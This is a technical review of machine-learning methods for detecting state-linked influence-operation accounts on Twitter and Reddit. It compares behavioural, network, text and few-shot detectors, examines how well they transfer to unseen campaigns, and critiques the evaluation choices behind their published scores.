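An operator can change what an account writes more easily than how a team works. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (2026) treats operations as workplaces whose staff have roles and schedules, which should leave regular patterns in what accounts do and when. It scores accounts on the sequence of their actions and the time between them. For each of four Twitter operations, scores learned from some of the accounts separated other accounts in the same operation from ordinary users.

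*Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs*, by Ezzeddine and colleagues (2023), also uses the feedback that an account receives, such as replies, and ignores text, language and profile details. Twitter's archive has only the campaign accounts' own messages, so for one test the researchers used an existing collection of tweets about the 2020 US presidential election. They checked which accounts in it were on Twitter's lists of removed accounts, and found campaigns linked mainly to Iran, Cuba and Uganda. Campaign and control accounts therefore came from the same keyword search, which avoids many of the shortcuts that arise when researchers collect the two groups separately. However, the collection includes only what an account posted about the election, and about 90% of the campaign accounts' tweets were in English, so the test covers a narrow part of these operations.

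Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, measure how much an account's habits vary. Operators sometimes give an old account a new purpose, and bots may repeat one routine. The best version of the method on influence operations works as follows:

1. Write the account's history as a string of symbols, with T for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply and a dot for a long pause. A second string records whether each post contained text, links, hashtags, images or mentions.
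2. Cut both strings into sessions wherever the account was inactive for longer than a set time, such as an hour.
3. Measure the distance between each session and the one before it, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Count how many distances fall into each of ten equal ranges, once for actions and once for content. This gives 20 numbers per account.
5. Find the labelled accounts with the most similar 20 numbers, and give the account the label that most of them have.

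One way to measure distance is to subtract the cosine similarity from 1. Suppose an account publishes two posts and a repost in one session, and three reposts and a reply in the next. The counts of posts, reposts and replies are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.42 and a distance of 0.58. Cosine ignores the order of actions. The version that worked best on influence operations instead used file compression:

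$$\text{distance} = \frac{L_{\text{joined}} - L_{\text{shorter}}}{L_{\text{longer}}}$$

Each *L* is the length of a string after compression. The three strings are the two sessions joined, the session that compresses to fewer bytes, and the session that compresses to more. If the second session repeats the first, the joined string compresses to little more than one session does, so the distance is close to 0.

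Ariyarathne and colleagues tested this on 32 campaigns, each with equal numbers of campaign and control accounts. They classified each account using all the others in the same campaign's dataset as labelled examples. The mean F1 was 0.88, and individual campaigns ranged from 0.71 for Qatar to 1.00 for one Chinese and one Venezuelan campaign. Three methods that look for similar accounts had lower means: 0.76 for synchronised activity, 0.56 for hashtags and 0.53 for reposts.

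This comparison favours the new method, because the other three do not learn from labels. The hashtag method scored 0.67 on nine of the campaigns, which is the F1 for flagging every account in a sample where half the accounts belong to the campaign. The repost method did better where campaign accounts amplified the same posts. It scored 0.98 on the Spanish campaign, against 0.81 for the behaviour-change method, and 0.99 against 0.94 on a botnet of 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts.

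The mean of 0.88 is probably somewhat too high for two other reasons. Ariyarathne and colleagues tried eight versions of the method, with means from 0.73 to 0.88, and up to ten neighbours, then reported the best result on the same accounts they had used to choose it. The 20 numbers may also reflect how active an account was. An account with three sessions produces only two distances, which can fill at most two of the ten ranges, while a busy account will fill many more. Most controls posted only occasionally during those weeks, so the classifier could be detecting sparse histories.

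Members of the same campaign changed their behaviour in similar ways, but the pattern differed from campaign to campaign. This method therefore needs labelled accounts from the campaign it is meant to detect.

### Modelling an account's choices

Schneider and colleagues modelled each account as following a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For Reddit, they defined 12 states, such as having just received a reply that disagreed, and six actions: starting a thread, commenting on a thread's original post, waiting for a reply, and replying to another comment in agreement, disagreement or neither.

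The simplest estimate of a policy comes from counting. If *n*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the account took action *a* in state *s*, then

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{n(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} n(s,a')}$$

Suppose an account received ten disagreeing replies. It responded by waiting six times, starting a new thread three times and arguing back once. The probabilities for that state are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Doing this for all 12 states gives 72 numbers per account, which go into a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees.

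The researchers also tried two more elaborate estimates. One trains a simulated user until a second model cannot tell its choices from the real account's. The other, inverse reinforcement learning, infers which outcomes the account seems to value and derives a policy from them. Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara applied inverse reinforcement learning to Internet Research Agency accounts on Twitter in 2020 and reached an AUC of 0.89.

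The campaign accounts came from a list of 944 that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency and published in April 2018. Most had no recorded activity, and only 99 had at least ten interactions. Schneider and colleagues took controls from 11,965 users of 15 subreddits on news, politics, human rights and sexual identity. In each of 25 runs, they matched every campaign account with a control that had a similarly long history. A classifier therefore cannot identify campaign accounts by the length of their histories, as it can in the Twitter data, where campaign timelines are long.

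| Evidence | First three actions | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, by counting | 0.914 | 0.939 |
| Policy, by simulated user | 0.889 | 0.949 |
| Policy, by inverse reinforcement learning | 0.889 | 0.934 |
| Text embeddings | 0.742 | 0.912 |

All these scores are median macro-F1. Counting scored highest when there was little evidence, and the more elaborate methods improved on it by at most 0.01 with full histories. The Russian accounts often began by starting several threads in quick succession, while ordinary newcomers more often replied in existing threads. This difference largely explains why three actions could be enough.

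The policies may not be necessary either. Schneider and colleagues also tested symbol strings like those of Ariyarathne and colleagues, reduced to three actions and some pause markers. After ten actions, a classifier that only counted the symbols had a mean macro-F1 of 0.898, and the three policy methods scored between 0.895 and 0.902. These figures, from the paper's supplement, are lower than the main text's median of 0.914 for counting after only three actions, so they may come from different runs. Even so, most of the signal appears to be in how often an account starts threads and how long it pauses, which a much simpler classifier can detect.

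The performance gap between policies and text would be fairly reliable evidence even if the controls had been drawn from different topics than the campaign accounts, because a topic difference would help the text classifier, which still did worse. However, the sample covers only one actor on one platform. The simulated-user version would also raise many false alarms in practice. After ten actions, it found 89% of the campaign accounts and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the controls. At the same rates, it would flag about 1,020 of the 11,965 ordinary users and 88 of the 99 campaign accounts, a precision of 0.08.

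Fifty of the 99 accounts mainly started threads, 31 mainly commented on other people's original posts, and 18 were closer to ordinary users. Every version of the classifier missed the same three accounts, which mostly replied to others. Their posts contained no clear sign of a state operation. Reddit may have labelled them by mistake, or it may have had evidence that outsiders can't see, such as IP addresses.

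To test how easily an operator could avoid detection, the researchers replaced some of each account's actions with random ones. The counting method's macro-F1 fell from 0.944 to 0.934 with 10% replaced, and to 0.909 with 40% replaced. They also simulated hijacked accounts, whose first actions follow a genuine user's policy and whose later ones follow a campaign account's. Classifying by policy did slightly better than classifying by text when 10% of the history was genuine (0.901 against 0.881), but not when half was genuine (0.861 against 0.866). A determined operator would not act at random, and could copy the reply-heavy habits of the three accounts that the classifier missed.

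The method depends on language more than it seems to, because Schneider and colleagues used a language model to decide whether a reply agrees or disagrees. They trained the model on comments from five subreddits about topics such as Brexit and climate. Researchers would need a similar model to apply the method to another language, or they would have to drop the distinction between agreement and disagreement.

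Schneider and colleagues warn against comparing their scores directly with those of other studies. One earlier detector had an F1 of 0.978 on accounts from the same Reddit list, but it relied on similarity to known campaign accounts, and its controls were random users not matched by length of history.

### Position in a similarity network

A classifier can also learn where campaign accounts tend to be in a similarity network, whereas the methods above judge each account on its own. Luceri and colleagues used the same six groups of Twitter campaigns and the same combined network as in their ranking by centrality. They applied node2vec, which takes random walks along the network's links and gives each account a list of numbers, with similar lists for accounts that often appear on the same walks. They started 16 walks of 16 steps from every account, used lists of 128 numbers, and trained a random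 forest on these lists and the labels.

They evaluated the classifier with ten-fold cross-validation. It averaged a precision of 0.96, an AUC of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.82. Ranking accounts by centrality gave an AUC of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.76. Only about 4% of the accounts the classifier flagged were genuine, but its precision and F1 imply that it missed more than a quarter of the campaign accounts.

When the researchers put the accounts from all six groups into a single network, precision stayed at 0.95, recall was 0.70 and AUC fell slightly to 0.92. They also trained on accounts active before a certain year and tried to identify those that joined an operation later. With data up to 2017, the F1 was above 0.70 and precision was nearly perfect, even though many campaign accounts became active only in 2018 and 2019. Splitting the data by date is closer to how a platform would use a classifier than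 splitting it at random. But the later accounts could belong to campaigns whose earlier members were in the training data, so the result doesn't show that the classifier can recognise a new operation.

The network approach has no fixed minimum number of posts, but it cannot assign a position to an account with no links. Links from fast reposts connected 71% of the Cuban campaign's accounts but 11% of those from Egypt and the UAE, and identical hashtag sequences connected 17% of the Chinese accounts. The combined network still leaves out about one in six Chinese accounts. Researchers often also discard accounts with few posts, and Pote and colleagues require at least ten. Building the network requires the histories of every account in the conversation, and adding accounts normally means rerunning node2vec.

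A narrower approach needs only the replies to one post. In *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, Pote, Elmas and colleagues studied campaigns that use many accounts to support or harass someone in the replies. They trained one classifier to detect targeted posts (AUC 0.88) and another to detect which of the replying accounts took part (AUC 0.97). This approach would miss campaigns that do not use reply attacks.

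### IOHunter

Minici, Luceri and colleagues (2024), in *IOHunter*, combined text with the similarity network. Their detector, IOHunter, has five stages:

1. Build five similarity networks, from reposts, links, hashtags, similar text and reposts within ten seconds. Merge them into one, as Luceri and colleagues did.
2. Turn every post into an embedding with a multilingual language model, then average the embeddings for each account. The language model does not change during training.
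3. Count each account's links in the merged network and put it in one of several groups according to that number.
4. Combine the text and the link count through cross-attention, which uses each to decide how much weight to give parts of the other.
5. Pass the result to a graph neural network, which updates each account's numbers using those of the accounts it is linked to. It does this twice, so information can travel two links, and then outputs the probability that the account belongs to a campaign.

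Cross-attention is the least familiar step. Let *c̃* be an account's text, as a list of numbers, and *g̃* its link count, converted into a list of the same length. The model computes weights for the text from the link count, and weights for the link count from the text:

$$z = (\alpha_c \odot \tilde{c}) \,\|\, (\alpha_g \odot \tilde{g}), \qquad \alpha_c = \text{ReLU}(W'_c\, g + b'_c), \qquad \alpha_g = \text{ReLU}(W'_g\, c + b'_g)$$

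Here *c* and *g* are the original text and link-count inputs, and training sets the values of *W′* and *b′*. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number, ‖ joins two lists end to end, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If an account's text is (2, 1) and its link count gives the weights (0, 1.5), the weighted text is (0, 1.5). The link count has reduced the first text feature to zero and increased the second from 1 to 1.5.

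Minici and colleagues tested IOHunter on campaigns from six countries, using the data from Seckin and colleagues and merging the campaigns of each country. They randomly assigned 60% of a country's accounts to training, 20% to validation, which they used to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and 20% to testing. The scores are macro-F1, averaged over five runs:

| | UAE | Cuba | Russia | Venezuela | Iran | China | Average |
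|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the network | 9,242 | 19,822 | 666 | 4,980 | 12,977 | 22,694 | |
| Campaign share | 36% | 2% | 38% | 11% | 32% | 3% | |
| Centrality cut-off | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.877 | 0.951 | 0.608 | 0.637 | 0.750 |
| Text alone | 0.862 | 0.904 | 0.840 | 0.927 | 0.852 | 0.759 | 0.857 |
| node2vec and random forest | 0.970 | 0.915 | 0.834 | 0.903 | 0.805 | 0.839 | 0.878 |
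| IOHunter | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.923 | 0.991 | 0.966 | 0.929 | 0.964 |

IOHunter scored highest for every country, and its lead over node2vec ranged from 0.02 for the UAE to 0.16 for Iran. The comparison with the text-only classifier, which used only each account's five most popular tweets, is less fair because IOHunter averaged all of an account's tweets.

To find out which parts of the design matter, the researchers removed them one at a time, a procedure called an ablation study:

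| | UAE | Cuba | Russia | Venezuela | Iran | China | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.923 | 0.991 | 0.966 | 0.929 | 0.964 |
| Without the network | 0.985 | 0.962 | 0.898 | 0.869 | 0.917 | 0.572 | 0.868 |
| Without text | 0.825 | 0.869 | 0.880 | 0.983 | 0.844 | 0.911 | 0.885 |
| Without cross-attention | 0.985 | 0.852 | 0.900 | 0.975 | 0.951 | 0.664 | 0.888 |

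The classifier relied almost entirely on text for the UAE, where removing text lowered macro-F1 by 0.16 and removing the network lowered it by only 0.003. The network mattered more than text for Venezuela and, much more so, for China, where macro-F1 fell from 0.929 to 0.572 without it. Only 3% of the accounts in the Chinese data belong to campaigns, so a classifier that labelled every account genuine would have a macro-F1 of about 0.49.

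The text-only classifier scored 0.759 on the Chinese campaigns with just five tweets per account, so text does contain useful evidence about them. Part of the drop probably occurs because this kind of model is hard to train when campaign accounts are rare. The version without cross-attention, which simply joins text and link count, supports this explanation. Its scores varied greatly between runs for China and Cuba, the two countries with the lowest share of campaign accounts, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.18. In the other four countries, cross-attention raised the score by an average of only 0.014, so its main benefit seems to be more stable training.

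Minici and colleagues did not compare IOHunter with a classifier that used only post counts and active days, so it is unclear how much of IOHunter's 0.964 comes from shortcuts. Two of its inputs could reveal the length of an account's history. Longer timelines raise link counts, and an average of thousands of embeddings varies much less than an average of 40, which a classifier might be able to detect.

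The experiments with few labels also suggest that some of the differences are large and simple. Minici and colleagues trained IOHunter on 0.1% of the usual training accounts, and its average score was 0.94 for Venezuela, 0.85 for the UAE and 0.83 for Cuba, though the Cuban result had a standard deviation of 0.17. The score for China was 0.54, barely better than labelling everyone genuine. The Venezuelan classifier had only about three training accounts. It can't learn much about a campaign's tactics from so few, but it could learn that one group posts far more than the other, or writes about different things.

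IOHunter's scores also exclude accounts that share nothing with any other account. The Cuban network has 19,822 accounts, while the dataset from Seckin and colleagues has 30,602 for the same campaign. The merged network contains about 91% of the campaign accounts and 64% of the controls, and an analyst would have to decide separately how to handle the rest. Like the node2vec classifier, IOHunter needs the histories of everyone in the conversation. Unlike that classifier, it can be applied to accounts that were not in the network during training, so Minici and colleagues could test it on countries they had left out, where its scores were lower.

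## Testing on a campaign the detector has not seen

IOHunter's average macro-F1 of 0.96 comes from a within-campaign test. A platform looking for the next influence operation has no labelled accounts from it. Cross-campaign tests imitate this situation by training a detector on some campaigns and testing it on others. Scores usually fall, sometimes by a few points and sometimes almost to chance, and the size of the drop varies even among studies that use Twitter's archive.

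### Five tests, from easy to hard

| Test | Labelled accounts in training | Accounts to classify |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts of a known campaign | Part of the campaign | The rest of it |
| Later campaign by a known actor | The actor's earlier campaigns | A campaign that the platform removed later |
| Unseen actor | Other actors' campaigns | Campaigns by an actor with none in training |
| Unseen actor, later period | Other actors' campaigns up to a certain date | The unseen actor's activity after that date |
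| Another platform | Campaigns on one platform | Campaigns on a different one |

Researchers can make even the easiest test somewhat harder. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media* (2023) splits each operation's timeline at the median point between its first and last tweets. It trains a classifier on the earlier tweets and tests it on the later ones, excluding every account that appeared in the training set. The classifier therefore can't score well by recognising accounts from its training data, but the training and test tweets still come from the same operator.

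The studies in this section all trained and tested on Twitter, so none of them shows whether a detector transfers to another platform. Few other platforms have published labelled accounts, and some evidence, such as the name of the app that sent a tweet, does not carry over. One substitute is a simulation in which the coordinated accounts are known, such as *TeleTwin*, which models crisis discussion on Telegram. A simulation can show that a detector fails, but a good score is convincing only to the extent that the simulated operators behave like real ones.

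The usual way to test on unseen actors is to leave out one at a time:

1. Group the campaigns by actor, so that Iran_2 is not in the training data when the test is on Iran_3. Set one actor aside together with its control accounts.
2. Train on all the other actors, and use only their accounts to choose the detector's settings.
3. Score the detector on the actor that was set aside.
4. Repeat until every actor has been set aside once, then report each score as well as the average.

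The individual scores matter because an average can hide an actor on which the detector fails.

### Six published detectors on the same campaigns

Tian and Rizoiu published the widest comparison in November 2026. They used 20 Twitter campaigns in which at least 60% of posts were in English, training on 12 and holding out eight for testing. They matched controls to campaigns by topic and volume of activity, and campaign accounts made up half of each test set. With that balance, random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 0.5, and a detector that gives every account the same label scores 0.33.

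They first trained detectors on one actor and tested them on the same actor or on another. Detectors that used text, the way posts spread, or both had average scores of 0.84 to 0.92 on the same actor and 0.52 to 0.55 on a different one. Scores on a different actor varied widely with the pair. Training on the Internet Research Agency gave a score of 0.72 on accounts linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and 0.55 on Chinese accounts.

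They then compared six published detectors under increasingly difficult conditions. Four of them judge each account separately: a random forest that uses summary figures on behaviour, the language model BERT trained on an account's posts, a neural network that follows how posts spread, and MetaTroll. Tian, Zhang and Lau (2023), in *MetaTroll*, had designed this last one to adapt to a new campaign from a few labelled accounts. The other two use similarity networks: the combined network from Luceri and colleagues, and IOHunter. The scores are macro-F1:

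| Detector | Same campaigns, new accounts | Known actor, later | Unseen actor | Unseen actor, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| BERT | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Spread of posts | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| MetaTroll | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Combined similarity network | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| IOHunter | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The six detectors' scores differ by at most 0.09 in the within-campaign test, but by up to 0.35 on an unseen actor's later activity. On familiar campaigns, BERT scores higher than the detector that follows how posts spread, but it scores lower everywhere else, so a within-campaign ranking is a poor guide to which detector to deploy. A detector with no useful evidence that puts most accounts in one class would score about 0.37 or 0.44, so these scores do not mean that the detectors had campaign accounts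 and controls backwards.

The variety of the training data also matters. Tian and Rizoiu trained their own detector in the ordinary way, once on one campaign and once on all 12. Its score on new accounts from familiar campaigns barely changed (0.91 and 0.90), but its score on unseen actors rose from 0.43 to 0.62.

Recent training data also helped. The version trained on campaigns from 2018 to 2020 scored 0.74 on campaigns from 2021. When Tian and Rizoiu withheld the 2020 campaigns from training, the score fell to 0.55.

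The main proposal, IO-AI, adds simulated operators to the training data. Software agents first copy which emotion real campaign accounts express, whether they write or retweet, and how long they wait. Each agent then plays repeatedly against a detector, and the two take turns learning from the results. The agent gets rewards for evading detection, attracting engagement, or both. Finally, a single detector trains against the agents from all these contests, starting with the easiest to catch. This detector scored 0.81 on unseen actors and 0.74 on their later activity.

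That is only 0.02 above IOHunter on both tests, too small a difference to show which is better. The gain over ordinary training is much larger, especially against operators who adapt. When Tian and Rizoiu trained new agents to evade detectors that were already trained, IO-AI missed 18% to 23% of them, while the same detector with ordinary training missed 52% to 81%. But the new agents were the same kind of software as the ones IO-AI had trained against, and a human team may find ways to evade it that the agents cannot.

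The unseen-actor results may also rest on very few accounts. Only two of the eight held-out campaigns come from countries with no campaign in training: one from Ghana and Nigeria with 70 accounts, and one from Saudi Arabia with 33. If these make up the whole test, the 95% margin of error on a score near 0.8 is about 0.06. Tian and Rizoiu report standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.06, but these measure variation between training runs, so they do not cover this uncertainty.

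Detection varies more between campaigns than the averages suggest. Tian and Rizoiu set the ordinary detector's threshold so that it flagged 10% of genuine accounts. It then found 93% of the accounts in a Chinese file from 2019 and 90% of those in the Internet Research Agency's 2018 file, but it had trained on those actors and years. It found 42% of the GRU's 51 accounts, while IO-AI found 73%. IO-AI also raised recall on the Internet Research Agency's 2020 file from 76% to 88%, but that file has only five accounts.

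### IOHunter with one country left out

Minici and colleagues tested IOHunter on each of their six countries after training it on the other five. They also tested it after fine-tuning, which continued its training on a few labelled accounts from the new country. They described these as 0.1% of that country's training accounts. For comparison, they trained a model from scratch on the 0.1% alone. The last row gives the number of accounts in that 0.1%, calculated from the 60% of each country's accounts used for training.

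| Macro-F1 | UAE | Cuba | Russia | Venezuela | Iran | China | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same country | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.923 | 0.991 | 0.966 | 0.929 | 0.964 |
| Trained on the other five | 0.839 | 0.899 | 0.798 | 0.910 | 0.728 | 0.581 | 0.793 |
| Other five, then 0.1% | 0.890 | 0.913 | 0.851 | 0.921 | 0.738 | 0.649 | 0.827 |
| 0.1% only | 0.853 | 0.831 | 0.661 | 0.942 | 0.677 | 0.536 | 0.750 |
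| *Accounts in 0.1%* | 5.5 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 13.6 | |

The average score falls from 0.96 to 0.79 when the detector is tested on a country it has not seen. The drop is less than 0.10 for Cuba and Venezuela, 0.24 for Iran and 0.35 for China. China's score of 0.58 is not far above the 0.49 that a classifier would get by labelling every account in the Chinese data genuine.

The paper reports that training on other countries and then fine-tuning raises macro-F1 by just over 10%, from 0.750 for a model trained only on 0.1% of the local data to 0.827. Fine-tuning accounts for an average gain of 0.034 over training on the other five countries alone, with the largest gains for China, Russia and the UAE. One plausible reason is that the campaign's share of accounts ranges from 2% in Cuba to 38% in Russia, so a few local examples could correct how readily the model flags an account. In Venezuela,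 the model trained on about three local accounts beat both models trained on the other countries.

The Russian result is difficult to interpret. Russia has about 400 training accounts, so 0.1% is less than half an account. Minici and colleagues must have used at least one, but they do not say how many. A single account would give the model an example of only one class, yet fine-tuning raised the Russian score from 0.798 to 0.851, and the model trained on the 0.1% alone scored 0.661.

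The fine-tuned scores may also depend on more labels than the stated 0.1%. Minici and colleagues describe shrinking only the training set, not the validation set that determines when training stops. If the validation set stayed at 20% of each country's accounts, it had about 133 labelled Russian accounts and 4,500 Chinese ones. An analyst facing a new operation would have none of these labels. The scores for training on the other five countries do not depend on the 0.1%, so they are better evidence of how a detector would perform on a new operation.

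IOHunter averages 0.79 here, the same as its score on unseen actors in Tian and Rizoiu's comparison, but the match is probably a coincidence because the two tests differ in countries, controls and the share of campaign accounts. Minici and colleagues did not split the data by date, so the model could train on campaigns that came after the one it was tested on.

### Transfer between Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations

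In *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning*, Gabriel, Broniatowski and Johnson obtained much better transfer. They took two campaigns each from Russia, China and Iran, and kept the one Twitter removed later for testing. They tested on each of these twice, once after training on the same country's earlier campaign and once after training on the other two countries' earlier campaigns.

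Each account's features were the websites it linked to and its position in a network. The network connected accounts that had shared at least ten of the same links within 15 minutes of each other. The limit on websites typical of the campaigns was very strict: the classifiers saw only those whose share of the campaigns' links was at most about half their share of ordinary users' links. The table compares F1 for a random forest and a graph neural network:

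| Test campaign | Campaign accounts in training: same country / other two | Random forest: same country | Random forest: other two | Graph network: same country | Graph network: other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2020 | 2,702 / 1,920 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| China, 2020 | 377 / 4,826 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Iran, 2021 | 1,158 / 3,850 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The graph network did slightly better on Russia and China after training on other countries than after training on their own earlier campaigns. For China this is less surprising, because the foreign campaigns provided 13 times as many training accounts. Iran was the hardest country for the random forest, and also for the graph network when it was trained on other countries. The random forest had the highest scores on held-back accounts from the training campaigns, averaging 0.975, but did worse than the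 neural networks on later campaigns. BERT's good within-campaign score did not carry over in Tian and Rizoiu's comparison either.

Several choices made this test easier. The filter kept only accounts with at least 300 tweets, 200 shared links and ten links in common with other accounts, so it removed campaign accounts that leave little evidence. About 61% of the 9,793 controls were random users, and the rest were political accounts or accounts that had interacted heavily with the campaigns. Gabriel and colleagues also chose the limit on websites using charts that included scores on the test campaigns, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

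The Chinese test set also has a problem. The preprint lists 4,201 accounts that Twitter removed in May 2020, but Tian and Rizoiu report 348,608 posts in that month's release, far too few for each account to have 300. Either the filter did not apply to these accounts or they came from a different release, which might not be later than the training data.

### Learning from a few labelled accounts

MetaTroll assumes that an analyst has already confirmed a few accounts in the new campaign. Tian and colleagues trained it on six campaigns, from Iran, Russia, Venezuela and Nigeria, in three stages:

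1. Train BERT on all six campaigns to separate campaign accounts from controls, then freeze it.
2. Insert adapters, small extra layers inside BERT, and train them so that a few updates on a handful of accounts are enough to learn a new campaign. Training repeats this exercise many times: it adapts on one small sample of a campaign, checks the result on another, and adjusts the starting point.
3. Give each campaign its own copy of the adapter and its own classifier. The classifier compares an account with the average campaign account and the average control in the sample.

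For a new campaign, MetaTroll repeats the third stage with five or ten labelled accounts of each class. Tian and colleagues tested this on four English-language campaigns, two from Russia and two from unseen actors, Uganda and China. MetaTroll's accuracy averaged 76% with five examples of each class and 79% with ten. BERT alone, trained on the same five, averaged 55%. GPT-3, which received the examples in its prompt, averaged 60% with five and 74% with ten. MetaTroll did best on the Chinese campaign (81%) and worst on the GRU's (73%), so an unseen actor was not always harder than a Russian one.

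The 76% is less impressive given the choice of controls. Half of each test set was campaign accounts, a quarter was random users and a quarter was people who had used the campaign's popular hashtags. A classifier that only recognised the campaign's topic would reach 75% accuracy by labelling everyone correctly except the hashtag users. Tian and colleagues included hashtag users to prevent the task from becoming topic detection, but they report no separate score for them. In Tian and Rizoiu's comparison, where the controls were matched by topic, MetaTroll scored lower on unseen actors (0.65), which is consistent with the possibility that the 76% may partly reflect topic recognition.

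MetaTroll retained its accuracy on earlier campaigns much better than competing methods did. After it had adapted to all four campaigns in sequence, its accuracy on the first fell from 73% to 71%, while that of a standard method for learning from few examples fell from 70% to 58%. MetaTroll has this advantage because it keeps a separate adapter for each campaign. It runs every adapter on an account and uses the most confident prediction. The choice of adapter also identifies the account's campaign correctly about 85% of the time.

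MetaTroll was less accurate in other languages. With a multilingual model in place of BERT, its accuracy averaged 66% on four further campaigns aimed at audiences in Thailand, Mexico and Venezuela and at French speakers. Adding the accounts' images and the text inside them raised this to 73%. A few labels and a language model therefore help, but MetaTroll still scores well below detectors tested on familiar campaigns.

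### A detector that found 94% of unseen accounts

Saeed, Ali and colleagues (2024) report the most optimistic result in *Unraveling the Web of Disinformation*. They described each account with 45 numbers, including its age, followers, language, posting hours, sentence length and the apps it posted from. They trained a random forest on one of 19 campaigns at a time and tested it on all the others. The model trained on the Internet Research Agency's 2018 campaign found 24,247 of 25,667 accounts from other campaigns, or 94%. Some campaigns were too small to train on, including one Russian campaign with only a few accounts.

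The 94% is recall, because the test contained no genuine accounts. Saeed and colleagues measured false alarms separately on 629 random Twitter users, and the classifier flagged 11 of them, or 1.75%. Most of these users would never have discussed the campaigns' topics, and the training controls were also random users. Profile information alone, such as an account's age, language and number of tweets, gave a within-campaign F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for all 45 numbers. This is similar to the bot datasets in which verification status or an account's creation date was nearly enough to identify the bots.

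Saeed and colleagues also tried the classifier on unlabelled accounts. Campaign accounts had often posted through an app named "Twitter for Android" with an extra space. The researchers concluded that only state-backed accounts used such imitation apps, partly because they found almost no trace of the apps in a sample of tweets from 2022. In a sample from 2017, they found 2,696 accounts that had posted from one of these apps, and their classifier flagged 116 of them. Either all these accounts were state-backed and the classifier missed 96% of them, or ordinary people used the apps too, which would make the apps much weaker evidence than the researchers suggest.

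### Where the studies agree, and why their numbers do not line up

The best-supported pattern is that network information transfers better than text alone. In Tian and Rizoiu's comparison, scores fell by 0.13 and 0.19 for the two network-based detectors when they moved from familiar campaigns to an unseen actor, and by between 0.24 and 0.39 for the other four. Gabriel and colleagues did not use the text of posts, but they measured how much each feature influenced one of their neural networks, and found that position in the network had roughly ten times as much influence as the choice of websites.

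IO-AI matched IOHunter while judging each account separately, so transfer can be improved without a network. The uneven results of unsupervised detectors also show that a network is not reliable for every campaign. Tests may exaggerate its value too, because sampling the genuine users removes many of the similar accounts that would have been the controls' neighbours, while the campaign accounts keep theirs.

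The scores themselves measure different things:

| Study | Measure | Score on new campaigns | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Rizoiu, six published detectors | Macro-F1, half the accounts from campaigns | 0.44 to 0.79 | Matched by topic and activity |
| Minici and colleagues | Macro-F1, 2% to 38% from campaigns | 0.58 to 0.91 | Seckin and colleagues' users of the campaign's hashtags |
| Gabriel and colleagues, all models | F1 | 0.71 to 0.95 | Mostly random users |
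| Tian and colleagues, five examples per class | Accuracy, half from campaigns | 0.73 to 0.81 | Half random, half hashtag users |
| Saeed and colleagues | Recall | Up to 0.94 | Random users, in a separate test |

The studies also differ in what they count as a new campaign. Minici and colleagues held out whole countries, while Tian and colleagues trained on a Russian campaign and tested partly on other Russian campaigns. Gabriel and colleagues discarded less active accounts, which the other studies handled differently.

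Results differ most between two random forests that judged accounts individually by their behaviour and profile. The one in Tian and Rizoiu's comparison had a macro-F1 of 0.44 on unseen actors, which is worse than guessing, while the one that Saeed and colleagues built found 94% of unseen accounts. The two classifiers used different features and training campaigns, and Tian and Rizoiu used matched users as controls where Saeed and colleagues used random users. Testing the classifier from Saeed and colleagues on matched controls would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of controls.

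## Why accuracy falls between campaigns

A classifier learns whatever separates the campaign accounts in its training data from the control accounts. Some of those differences are common to most influence operations, but others come from one operation's subject, its staff's habits or the years it ran, and help little with the next campaign. Shortcuts in data collection also vary between campaigns, which adds to the problem. Tian and Rizoiu point out that their detectors lost accuracy on archived campaigns, whose operators could not respond to them. Operators who do respond would probably lower accuracy further.

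### Topic and language

An agency can change its subject completely from one campaign to the next. The Internet Research Agency file that Twitter published in 2018 is mainly in Russian and English, and #maga is a characteristic hashtag. A file from 2020, covering five of the agency's accounts, contains English and Arabic and the hashtag #blacklivesmatter. In December 2021 Twitter disclosed 16 accounts linked to the agency that promoted pro-Russian views in the politics of the Central African Republic. A text classifier trained on the 2018 file would learn the vocabulary of American partisan politics, which would hardly help it find the 2021 network.

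Frequent retraining avoids this problem. In *Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations*, Alizadeh and colleagues trained and tested classifiers month by month for each campaign, and text features worked well. However, this required new labelled accounts every month.

*Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* provides the clearest evidence that classifiers memorise a campaign's material. Some of the web domains that Gabriel, Broniatowski and Johnson removed, such as riafan.ru and tel-avivtimes.com, were at least 10,000 times as common in the campaigns' links as in ordinary users' links. When the researchers varied how strict the removal was, F1 on held-out campaigns was highest if they kept only domains whose share of the campaigns' links was below about half to two-thirds of their share of ordinary users' links. This score fell almost steadily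 as they let more campaign-specific domains back in.

AUC, which does not depend on a cut-off, did not fall in the same way, so the classifier may still have ranked new accounts fairly well but used the wrong cut-off.

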